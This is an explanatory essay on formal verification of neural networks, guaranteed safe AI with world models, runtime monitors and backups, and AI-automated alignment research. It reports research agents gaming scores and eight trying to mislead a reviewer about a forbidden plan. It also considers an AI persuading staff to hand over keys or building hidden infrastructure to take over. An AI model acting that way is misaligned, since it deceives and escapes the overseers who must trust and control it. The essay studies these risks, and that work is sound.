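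Tools could prove all 18 properties of a network with 138 million weights but had trouble with transformers about 2,000 times smaller. These results aren't directly comparable, because α,β-CROWN's developers proposed the transformer tasks and left out any that a simple method could already prove, so the remaining ones were hard. Difficulty depends on the type of network and the exact property as well as on size. The transformers were also simplified, with two or three layers, and classified only about 60% of images correctly.

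Training a network with verification in mind makes proofs easier but tends to reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained this way that correctly labels 83.5% of a standard set of small images, compared with well over 90% for ordinary networks. For 66% of the images, a verifier could prove that the answer was correct and stable under tiny changes to the image. A network trained for changes up to four times as large labeled 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove stability for 35%.

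Eight of the thirteen tools also gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, another strong tool gave 94, and an early prototype gave 955. One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, compared with 123 for the winner. A false proof would probably go unnoticed there, because the α,β-CROWN team had also left out tasks with known counterexamples. ACT had given ten wrong answers elsewhere.

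Most network verifiers report only a verdict, so a safety case that relies on one also relies on the verifier's code being correct. They have no equivalent of the small checker in a proof assistant, although researchers are working on it, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers, so very close cases can come out differently on different computers.

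AI may help here too. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks in the main part of the competition, compared with the winner's 3,164, and gave no wrong answers. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning they wrote it largely by giving instructions to an AI.

### Language models

Verification is harder for text than for images. Text changes by whole word-pieces rather than by small amounts, as a pixel's brightness can, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run a model and look at its answers may have to try every possible text to prove something about all of them. A practical proof therefore needs a set of inputs with a simple description, such as all texts that follow a fixed pattern.

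Another approach is to limit how much each layer of a network can magnify a change in its input. These limits multiply across layers, so if each of 50 layers could double a change, the guarantee for the whole network would allow it to grow by a factor of 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. Much stricter limits would prevent attention from focusing sharply on one word, which the paper argues models need to do for some kinds of step-by-step calculation.

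The chatbot filter in the competition avoids these problems because its proof covers very little. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network of only 4,000 weights uses them to decide whether the sentence belongs to a given class. The proof covers the network but not the language model. For each sentence, it applies only to numbers within a fixed range around those of its known paraphrases, and a new paraphrase could fall outside that range.

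Researchers have started to prove things about parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that findings about attention on one input also hold for everything numerically close to it. The experiments include single layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights. In the first layer, verifying each of five samples took about a second. This is useful progress for interpretability, but it is still far from a proof about what the whole model writes.

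### Shorter proofs through understanding

The two-neuron network has an even simpler proof than the ones above. The network computes the distance between *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and two numbers between 0 and 1 can't be more than 1 apart. Someone who sees this can write the proof without splitting it into cases or using straight lines.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, and tried to prove that the models were right at least a certain share of the time. The most obvious proof runs the model on every list, which means about 17 million lists if there are 64 possible numbers and four places. If researchers know that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it, they can instead check how much more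 strongly it attends to each number than to each smaller one. This takes only a few thousand comparisons, from which they can work out a guarantee for all the lists at once.

The researchers compared 102 ways of constructing such a proof. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. So proof length could measure how well researchers understand a model, regardless of whether their explanation sounds convincing. Ambitious interpretability and formal verification would then partly be the same project, because researchers would need interpretability to keep proofs short enough to be practical.

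They also found that, even in these tiny models, many small deviations from the ideal calculation had no pattern that anyone could identify. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the deviations push the answer the wrong way, so the guaranteed accuracy can be far below the real accuracy. ARC's probabilistic explanations avoid this problem by giving up certainty.

### The distance to frontier models

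GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, more than 1,000 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 competition and more than two million times as many as the transformers. Better algorithms, faster hardware and AI-written tools could all narrow this gap. Verification times for a fixed problem can fall quickly, as they did for the collision-avoidance tasks.

The kind of property being verified is a bigger obstacle. Most competition tasks take a particular image or sentence and test whether the network's answer stays the same under small changes to it. Such a proof gives no assurance about a different image. The collision-avoidance and control tasks cover much wider ranges of inputs, but their networks take only two to six numbers as input. Each number has a clear physical meaning, and engineers can write the requirement as a few inequalities.

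Nobody can precisely specify properties like "the model never helps anyone make a biological weapon" or "the model isn't scheming". The same words may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another, and a plan may be harmful only because of what happens several steps later. A much faster verifier wouldn't help, because researchers have no precise set of unsafe outputs for it to check. Guaranteed safe AI would prove claims about the effects of the network's actions rather than about the network itself, but it also needs a specification of harm.

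## Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe in the real world?

Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, guaranteed safe AI, checks the effects of an AI's proposed actions, so it doesn't require anyone to understand the network that proposes them. But no proof can show that the world model used to predict those effects is true. Supporters and critics disagree mainly about how much this limit matters.

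### Guarding a power grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first plan for ARIA's programme, suggested balancing an electricity grid as one of the early uses. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment. The frequency of the current rises when generators supply too much power and falls when they supply too little. Today, human operators balance the grid with automatic systems that follow fixed rules, such as switching on backup power when the voltage drops, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*. Researchers have developed learned controllers for the many small devices at the edge of the grid, but the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project reports that grid operators haven't adopted them because they lack safety guarantees.

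In a simplified example, an island grid should run at 50 hertz, and an AI system proposes once a minute how much power the generators should produce. The specification is that the frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The world model contains two assumptions: demand will stay within 5 megawatts of its present level of 100 megawatts over the next minute, and a surplus or shortage of one megawatt that lasts a minute will move the frequency by at most 0.06 hertz.

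The frequency is now 50.1 hertz, and the AI proposes 102 megawatts. The verifier calculates that, in the worst case, demand could fall to 95 megawatts, leaving a surplus of 7 megawatts that could raise the frequency by 0.42 hertz to 50.52. That is over the limit, so the verifier rejects the proposal. The AI then proposes 100 megawatts. The surplus or shortage now can't exceed 5 megawatts, so the frequency stays between 49.8 and 50.4 hertz, and the verifier accepts the proposal.

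The verifier has proved that the frequency will stay within its limits for the next minute *if* the world behaves as the model allows. It hasn't proved that demand will change by less than 5 megawatts, that the frequency meter works, or that the generators will produce the power the AI sets. Engineers have to support those assumptions with records and tests. They also have to decide whether the frequency limits are the right requirement.

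Dalrymple and colleagues add a runtime monitor, which compares new measurements with the world model. If a factory starts up and demand jumps by 8 megawatts, the monitor detects that an assumption has failed and hands control to a backup controller. The backup might follow a simple rule for drawing on a battery reserve. It would probably run the grid less efficiently than the AI, but engineers could verify it under weaker assumptions. Switching the AI off without a backup wouldn't be safe, because the grid still needs a controller.

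The backup is useless if the AI has already brought the grid to a state from which it can't recover. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a design that deals with this. Nora Ammann, who co-authored the original proposal and now directs ARIA's programme, suggests that the verifier check whether the backup could still rescue the system after the AI's next couple of steps, so that the verifier has to look only a short way ahead.

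A real grid has far too many parts for such simple arithmetic. In the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann concedes that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be practical. The programme hopes to use learned certificates instead. One kind, a Lyapunov function, works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If every movement the rules allow lowers the ball, it must settle towards the bottom, and nobody has to calculate its path. An AI system can search for such a function and, as with other proofs, a much simpler program can check it. ARIA's *Funded projects* also describes a certificate's guarantee as conditional, in that it shows that a controller meets its specification when combined with a world model.

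### The model and the world

In a 2024 passage that Ammann quotes, Andrew Dickson objected that guarantees of this kind hold only for "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs in the code would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. A faulty transistor could still have stopped the software.

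Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. It may be true that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A sound over-approximation consists of statements like this. For example, the island grid's model gives a range for demand without specifying where in that range demand will fall.

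Ranges also help with Dickson's objection that nobody can measure the starting state of the world completely. Suppose the frequency meter is accurate only to within 0.05 hertz, so the true frequency is between 50.05 and 50.15 hertz. Under the 100-megawatt proposal, the frequency will stay between 49.75 and 50.45 hertz, which is still acceptable.

But a range can be too wide to be useful. If demand on the island could change by 10 megawatts instead of 5, the possible frequencies would span 1.2 hertz, which is more than the specification allows, so the verifier would reject every proposal. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, thinks this will usually happen. Replying to Ammann, he called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. In an earlier talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that the approach only moves the problem,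 because someone now has to show that the world model matches reality.

Moving the problem can still make it easier. Grid operators have long records of demand, and they can add reserves until the grid can tolerate the expected range. Their confidence in that range comes from past data, as confidence in a test result does. But a limit on how fast demand changes is a simple claim that outsiders can check, and an AI system can't make it look true by recognising that it is being tested.

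Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for someone to model. This is less convincing, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, whereas the verifier's model has to cover every plan the AI might propose. People must also be able to audit the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or intelligibility.

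AI systems could help build world models from data, but Dalrymple and colleagues rank a trained simulator that nobody can inspect only one step above having no world model at all. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that a verifier can analyse, with measurable error and a way to detect when they don't match reality. It cites early results for the separate parts but presents combining them as a goal for future research.

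### Missing laws and dangerous DNA

Dickson also objects that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a computer could derive proofs. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, replies that physicists do have complete laws for everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have reliable models of fluids, materials and circuits. Dalrymple and colleagues consider world models formally verified against the laws of physics, though they expect this to require an immense amount of computation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such models as a research direction and notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

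One participant in the debate answered Omohundro that knowing the laws of physics isn't enough. Someone who knew only particle physics and had never seen an experiment on water couldn't predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Engineers use approximations they have checked by experiment in particular conditions. That works well for bridges and power stations, but nobody has comparable models of the human body.

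The two sides argued most concretely about machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds took the proposal to require proof that such a machine's products are safe for humans. He said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson pointed out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered just 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Ammann thinks a much cruder model would be enough to show that a virus can't infect people. A virus has to enter human cells, so biologists could compare every protein it codes for with every protein on the surface of those cells. If no pair would let the virus in, it can't infect people. The method errs on the side of caution, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann admits this is too hard for current technology. Even if it worked, it would cover only human infection, and a toxin or a virus that kills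 crops would need a different model.

Omohundro says that his proposal, written with the physicist Max Tegmark, was far more modest. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is much more practical, but the board still has to judge which sequences are safe. However, the more ambitious idea that the critics attacked was also a real proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Omohundro and Tegmark, list a "bioengineering agent" that would verify whether a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit.

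### How strong is the guarantee?

Dickson believes that supporters are promising a failure rate of zero, when engineers can only estimate how often a physical system will fail. Ammann replies that in guaranteed safe AI, a guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of failure, such as a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. The weaker guarantees are estimates that improve with more computation, and they may miss a way the system could fail until the computer has run for long enough.

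Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose the island grid's model has a one in a million chance of being wrong in any given minute. The formula then guarantees a 99.86% probability of safety over a day, but only 59% over a year. The real probability could be much higher, since many errors in the model would do no harm.

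Dickson expects that any guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann thinks short guarantees could still be very useful. The AI could run for an hour at a time and switch to a safe mode unless the verifier had approved the next hour. This makes each proof easier, but it doesn't change the chance that the model will be wrong at some point during the year. The monitor and backup have to deal with those errors. If they handled 99 out of every 100, the chance of a year without an unhandled error would rise from 59% to about 99.5%.

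Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That objection is a little unfair, because the guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and the monitor checks whether they are met. It is a better objection to the word "guaranteed", which one commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI calls a misnomer if the approach is really one imperfect layer of defence among several.

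A monitor also needs enough warning, and the backup controller needs a safe state to return to. A power grid with large reserves has both. But if an AI system helps release a pathogen or publishes a dangerous secret, no backup controller can undo that.

### Putting harm into mathematics

Frequency limits are easy to write down, but a system can meet them and still cause harm. The AI on the island could keep the frequency steady by cutting off the hospital. If engineers forbade that, it might cut off the drinking water pumps instead. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a good measure stops being good once someone optimises for it. The specification has to be more accurate as the AI becomes more capable.

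Dalrymple suggests a broader specification, which limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. This would cover the hospital and the pumps. But the world model would then have to include the patients and what happens to them in a power cut, and someone would have to define "harm" mathematically. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) argues from information theory that any specification of such an ambiguous concept must be incomplete.

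Ammann answers that engineers can manage without a complete definition by listing the states that a particular system must avoid and asking other AI systems to look for missing cases. Specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts can also help. For example, "the car doesn't hit anyone" is fairly easy to formalise, whereas nobody can define exactly what counts as recognising a pedestrian correctly in a camera image.

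This is a reasonable answer for a grid or a car, where engineers know most of the ways harm can occur. It is much weaker for a chatbot, because the harm its advice does can depend on almost any fact about the person receiving it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that a chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. To verify that, researchers would need a reliable way to read a model's beliefs, which would first require a great deal of progress in interpretability.

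### Unknown faults and human minds

A commenter with an interest in verified software raised a related problem. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because that depends only on the program. But to prove that the program won't set off an unknown fault in a database server somewhere on the internet, the verifier would need the code of every system the program could reach, since a series of ordinary requests might be enough to crash a server.

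Over-approximation doesn't help here. A cautious world model would have to assume that an unverified server might do anything in response to any request, so only a program that sends no requests could be proved safe. A generator with a hidden fault in its control software poses the same problem for the island grid. Engineers can limit the AI to a few kinds of command and verify or thoroughly test the equipment that receives them. That is feasible for a power station but not for an AI agent with free use of the internet.

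People are even harder to model. Ammann says that guaranteed safe AI is for systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and a commenter asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology that is guaranteed to cover everything people might do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list a range of possible human behaviours, without assigning probabilities to them, and that the verifier should require the AI to be safe under all of them. This works for electricity use, because customers can't draw more power than their wiring can carry. But it fails for persuasion, because a person who has read a clever message might do almost anything, so the verifier would reject every message.

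Another commenter tried to solve this by limiting how much information the AI can convey. Ammann had suggested requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so each response conveys at most one bit of information. The commenter assumed that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than *N* bits, and proposed that people use the system no more than *N* times. But twenty yes-or-no signals can pick out one of about a million messages, and the time the AI takes to answer could convey more. The commenter conceded that nobody knows a safe value for *N*. Most useful questions also have more than one acceptable answer.

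Ammann doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It is better suited to areas that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating. He says supporters talk about closed, well-understood areas when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when arguing that they are necessary. This is probably the critics' strongest point. Guarantees could still be useful in particular industries, but they wouldn't cover the uses in which a general AI system has the most freedom to do harm.

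### Competing with general AI

Companies may not accept these limits if unverified systems can do more. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit, verified software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks it is too easy to turn a tool into an agent. A user can write a loop that asks the tool which action would be best and then carries it out automatically.

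The first of these arguments doesn't apply to every version of guaranteed safe AI. On the island grid, a neural network of any size can propose the power levels, because the verifier checks only the proposals. Omohundro claims that an AI that accepts only formally stated problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. That seems far too strong, because nobody has a formal specification of a good newspaper article or a tactful reply to an angry customer.

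Dalrymple set a much lower target. He thought rival powers might agree to wait if systems with guarantees could provide more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI and make the world safe enough for the rest within 15 years. By May 2026, Ammann thought a timely international agreement was less likely.

Hatfield-Dodds has also called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A commenter replied that this was unfair to a proposal less than a year old. As of May 2026, ARIA's programme was focusing first on cybersecurity and planned to expand into areas such as energy and medical devices as its tools improved. A demonstration on a working power grid would still be the best reply to Hatfield-Dodds.

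### Programs that no verifier can judge

Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. This may seem to make proving that an AI system is safe impossible.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) applies an older version of this argument, by Alan Turing, to AI. Suppose an AI system judges whether programs eventually stop. It always answers and never makes a false claim, but it may answer "don't know". Someone then writes a program that has the AI judge whether that same program stops. The program runs forever if the AI answers "it stops", and otherwise stops immediately.

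The AI can't answer "it stops", because giving that answer would make it false. It must give some other answer, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the AI never to make false claims can follow this reasoning and be certain that the program stops, but the AI can't tell them so. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that a safe and trusted system can't match people on every problem. They note that their definitions are strict and that systems that meet looser ones could still be useful.

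Omohundro replies to arguments from undecidability that nobody needs to verify every possible program, because engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are possible. For example, a programmer can make sure a calculation stops by limiting it to 100 steps. Guaranteed safe AI also puts the burden of proof on the AI. If an action is safe but the AI can't prove it, the verifier blocks the action and the backup takes over. The grid may then run less efficiently, but the verifier hasn't let anything dangerous through.

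Undecidability is a more serious problem for anyone trying to prove that an existing AI agent, which can write and run its own programs, will never misbehave. Limiting the agent's memory makes the question answerable in principle, but answering it may take an impossible amount of computation. Young reports a proof that even simplified versions of checking a system's meaning are intractable, and proposes physical limits that don't depend on the software. A fuse, for example, cuts off excessive current whatever the controller does.

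### Proving the infrastructure secure

The objections so far mostly concern proofs that an AI's own actions are safe. Omohundro is more interested in proving that the computers and machines around the AI are secure against attack. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, and sensors that erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them.

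Several of these objections are much weaker when the goal is to prove that a server is secure against an AI. Engineers can require a valid key for every login without defining harm. Rice's theorem is not much of an obstacle, because they can build the server to be verifiable. The problem of the unknown fault is also easier, because the server's owner can verify that one server against every possible request instead of asking all its users to prove that their programs are harmless. The proof doesn't need a model of the AI's aims or intelligence, as long as the AI can attack only through the channels that the proof covers. The seL4 kernel and the HACMS helicopter have shown that such proofs can help on real machines.

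Dickson's objection about the gap between model and world still applies, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their chips, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily tell whether their machine matches the one in the proof. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular machine, but this requires hardware that people can trust not to have a hidden fault. Human psychology also remains a problem, because an AI could get past a perfect login system by persuading an employee to hand over the key.

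Secure infrastructure would also leave some dangers in place. One critic would welcome better software security but said that it "isn't really an AI safety agenda". Others replied that better security would help people contain AI systems they don't trust and stop hostile states from stealing powerful models. Another commenter pointed out to Omohundro that an AI trying to take over could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that exists to be the most dangerous.

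## Will AI do this research, and should people wait for it?

Both strategies are slow partly because they take so much work. The seL4 proof took experts years, and ARC's researchers have explained only part of a network with 432 weights. If AI systems could do this work, they might do decades of research in a few years, and people might do better to wait for those systems.

How much time AI would save depends mostly on how much of the work it can't speed up. Suppose a research programme would take people 20 years, and AI makes 80% of the work a hundred times faster. That part would then take about two months, but the rest would still take four years. If AI could speed up 95% of the work instead, the whole programme would take about 14 months.

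In formal verification, AI can clearly speed up the search for proofs. Because a program checks every attempt, an AI system can fail thousands of times without wasting anyone's time. As proof search grows, Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which have no such checker and which people will need to audit carefully.

AI is also well suited to part of interpretability research. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls it "a dream problem for research agents", because the experiments run entirely on computers and researchers can test a finding by intervening on the network. But he thinks that during 2025 the bottleneck moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work.

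### Anthropic's automated researchers

The best evidence so far that AI can do safety research is an Anthropic study published in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to disguised harmful requests. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find ways to train small open models to behave better.

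The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

For example, a model that was honest 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards would score 0.75. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks. The researchers combined the scores using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve.

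Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and read one another's results. Each agent proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents never saw the test questions. A monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

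For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

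Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so owed something to luck. An agent's use of the model costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

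This is strong evidence that AI can make progress on problems with good measures and quick experiments. The measures mattered a lot, since the agents' improvements didn't generalise when they worked towards a single benchmark instead of several. People had chosen the benchmarks and checked them extensively before the agents began.

Ambitious interpretability has no comparable score. Every technique still gets zero on the strictest tests of faithfulness, so an agent couldn't use them to tell whether its changes helped, and a circuit can pass easier tests and still be wrong. The agents in Anthropic's study also changed how models behaved without having to explain why the changes worked, so Gao's worry about fixes that stop working on future systems applies to the agents' methods too.

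Some versions of the ambitious goal would suit such agents better because a computer could score their work. It could check how well they estimate a small network's accuracy from its weights, which is ARC's target, or measure the length of their proofs about a network's performance. Agents could work on either problem for days, though success on small networks might not carry over to large ones.

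### Agents that explain circuits

Researchers have also tried to automate interpretability. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that looks for features, proposes competing explanations of them and tests the explanations with new prompts. Such explanations are hard to evaluate because nobody knows the right answer for most networks.

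Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided this problem by using 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs. They told the agent which parts formed the circuit, and it had to work out what each part did by observing it, forming a hypothesis and testing that through interventions. The best model chose the right one of five broad roles for 79% of the parts, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common role. Another model correctly described the overall task for 83% of the networks. Written explanations of individual parts were weaker, and the best average score was 0.59 out of 1.

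The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed. They more often went wrong when testing those hypotheses, because the test was incomplete, the code failed or the result was inconclusive. The circuits were also very small, averaging about two parts, and the models didn't have to find them.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with published ones for six circuits, including the name-completion circuit in GPT-2. The agent seemed competitive with human experts. But the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could list the GPT-2 circuit's attention heads and what each one did without running any experiments, so it had evidently learned the published answer in training.

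The researchers then mixed scrambled data into the agent's experimental results. The agent's accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. So it did use the evidence, but it could do well with surprisingly poor evidence, perhaps because it remembered the answer.

The published answers weren't always reliable either. Earlier researchers had said that one head attended to the previous word, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. An evaluator who trusted the published label would have marked the agent down for noticing a real problem.

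They suggest a test that doesn't rely on a human's answer. If an agent claims that two heads do the same job, researchers can swap their weights and see whether the model's output changes. This can show that two heads are interchangeable, but someone still has to work out what job they do.

### Convincing work that is wrong

If explanations are hard to check, faster research may just produce more mistakes that people believe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this could happen even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where success has no clear definition. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is also systematically unreliable, such as deciding how much evidence a result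 on a test model provides about a real one.

Training makes this worse. If developers reward an AI system for research that human reviewers approve of, training removes only the errors those reviewers notice. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose the remaining errors, but in AI safety, people might discover them only after deploying a dangerous system.

Combining many results is also risky, because the studies can share errors. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing that a model is scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail when it is false, the chance is about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more shared errors than human research, because many agents may be copies of the same model.

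Anthropic's study shows a mild version of the problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. No cheating attempt became a reported result. But the model that looked for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the same things the agents missed.

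Other researchers found similar weaknesses when they reran interpretability research done by agents. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) reports that the agents' accounts were inconsistent and poorly justified. In one case, an agent reported a score of 0.66 for how well a circuit matched the model, but repeated runs gave 0.72. The agent had understated its result, but the reported number was still unreliable.

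*Can we safely automate alignment research*, by Joe Carlsmith, points out that people can evaluate either a piece of research or the process that produced it. A proof is unusually easy to evaluate directly. An explanation of a network is harder to evaluate, and an agent that tries thousands of explanations is more likely than a person to find one that passes a test for the wrong reason. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes judging explanations by whether they help experts catch a model's mistakes. This would be useful in medicine, where doctors can recognise a wrong diagnosis, but less useful for deception that no expert can recognise.

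### Which fields will AI automate first?

These differences affect which kinds of research AI is likely to take over first. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated* (2026) ranks ten fields by how easily people can check results and how much AI companies would gain from automating the work. It puts scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI on tasks people can't easily judge) first, interpretability second, and agent foundations (the mathematical theory of ideal agents) last.

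The essay gives interpretability the top score for ease of checking, mainly because researchers can see whether altering a model's activations changes its output. This reason applies much better to pragmatic work than to complete explanations, and the essay also predicts that new methods will need human insight. One commenter thought the most important parts of safety research would be the hardest to automate. They saw complete reverse-engineering as a possible exception, but doubted that current models could make new advances in it.

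The order matters because AI also speeds up research that makes AI more capable. Another forecast scored ten research areas on seven factors and predicted that most capability research would become ten times faster before safety research did, largely because the results of capability research are easier to measure. The forecaster spent about a week on it and was very unsure how to weight the factors. But if the prediction is right, dangerous systems may arrive while people are still waiting for AI to do safety research.

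### How ARIA changed its plans

ARIA has already had to decide which work to leave to future AI. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools for describing systems and proving things about them, specialised AI that could use those tools, and applications in areas such as power grids.

In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to build the specialised AI, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, and he now thought general models would soon gain many of the necessary abilities "by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed to do so. ARIA moved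 the £18 million it had set aside for the team, about 30% of the programme's budget, to the tools.

It then changed the applications too. ARIA had planned to show that people could get much of the benefit of powerful AI from a system with guarantees, with far less risk than a general chatbot poses. According to Ammann's programme page, this plan depended partly on the possibility that companies wouldn't make dangerous general-purpose AI openly available, but they did. ARIA cancelled a second round of funding for physical systems such as power grids, but let existing projects finish.

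By May 2026, Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new plan. The original programme was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, which verify its outputs before they take effect. Ammann now thought timely international agreement was less likely, so she put cybersecurity first. Verified software could make society harder to attack even without an agreement to restrict AI. A funding call that closed in July invited some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them.

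The change is encouraging evidence that finding proofs is tractable. ARIA acted on a forecast, but AI systems have since proved thousands of lemmas about software using only a general coding assistant. The change is much weaker evidence about specifications and world models, which ARIA continues to fund. One of its teams interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry to learn how the industry's supply chains work before modelling them. AI can help with interviews, but it can't remove the need to find out what people there know and want.

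The change also counts against the original strategy. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, the probability of producing useful proofs has gone up, but the benefit has gone down. Secure power stations and hospitals would be valuable, but they would give less protection than requiring all powerful AI to pass through a gatekeeper. Faster proof search does nothing to bring about an agreement to impose that requirement.

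Counting the people who work on formal verification can be a misleading way to judge how neglected it is, because some tasks in the field get much more attention than others. Few of these people may be training AI to write proofs, but AI companies improve that ability whenever they make better general models, so a small specialist team would add little. The companies have less reason to work out what a safe hospital supply chain requires or who should choose its acceptable level of risk.

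### Waiting or starting now

The case for waiting is strongest if AI and people do interchangeable work. Suppose people will put 1,000 researcher-years into a problem before the deadline, and each doubling of total effort has the same chance of solving it. One more researcher-year adds 0.1% to the total. If AI later brings the total to 100,000 researcher-years, the same extra year adds 0.001%, so it is worth about a hundredth as much. ARIA's specialised AI project seems to have been work that people and AI could do interchangeably.

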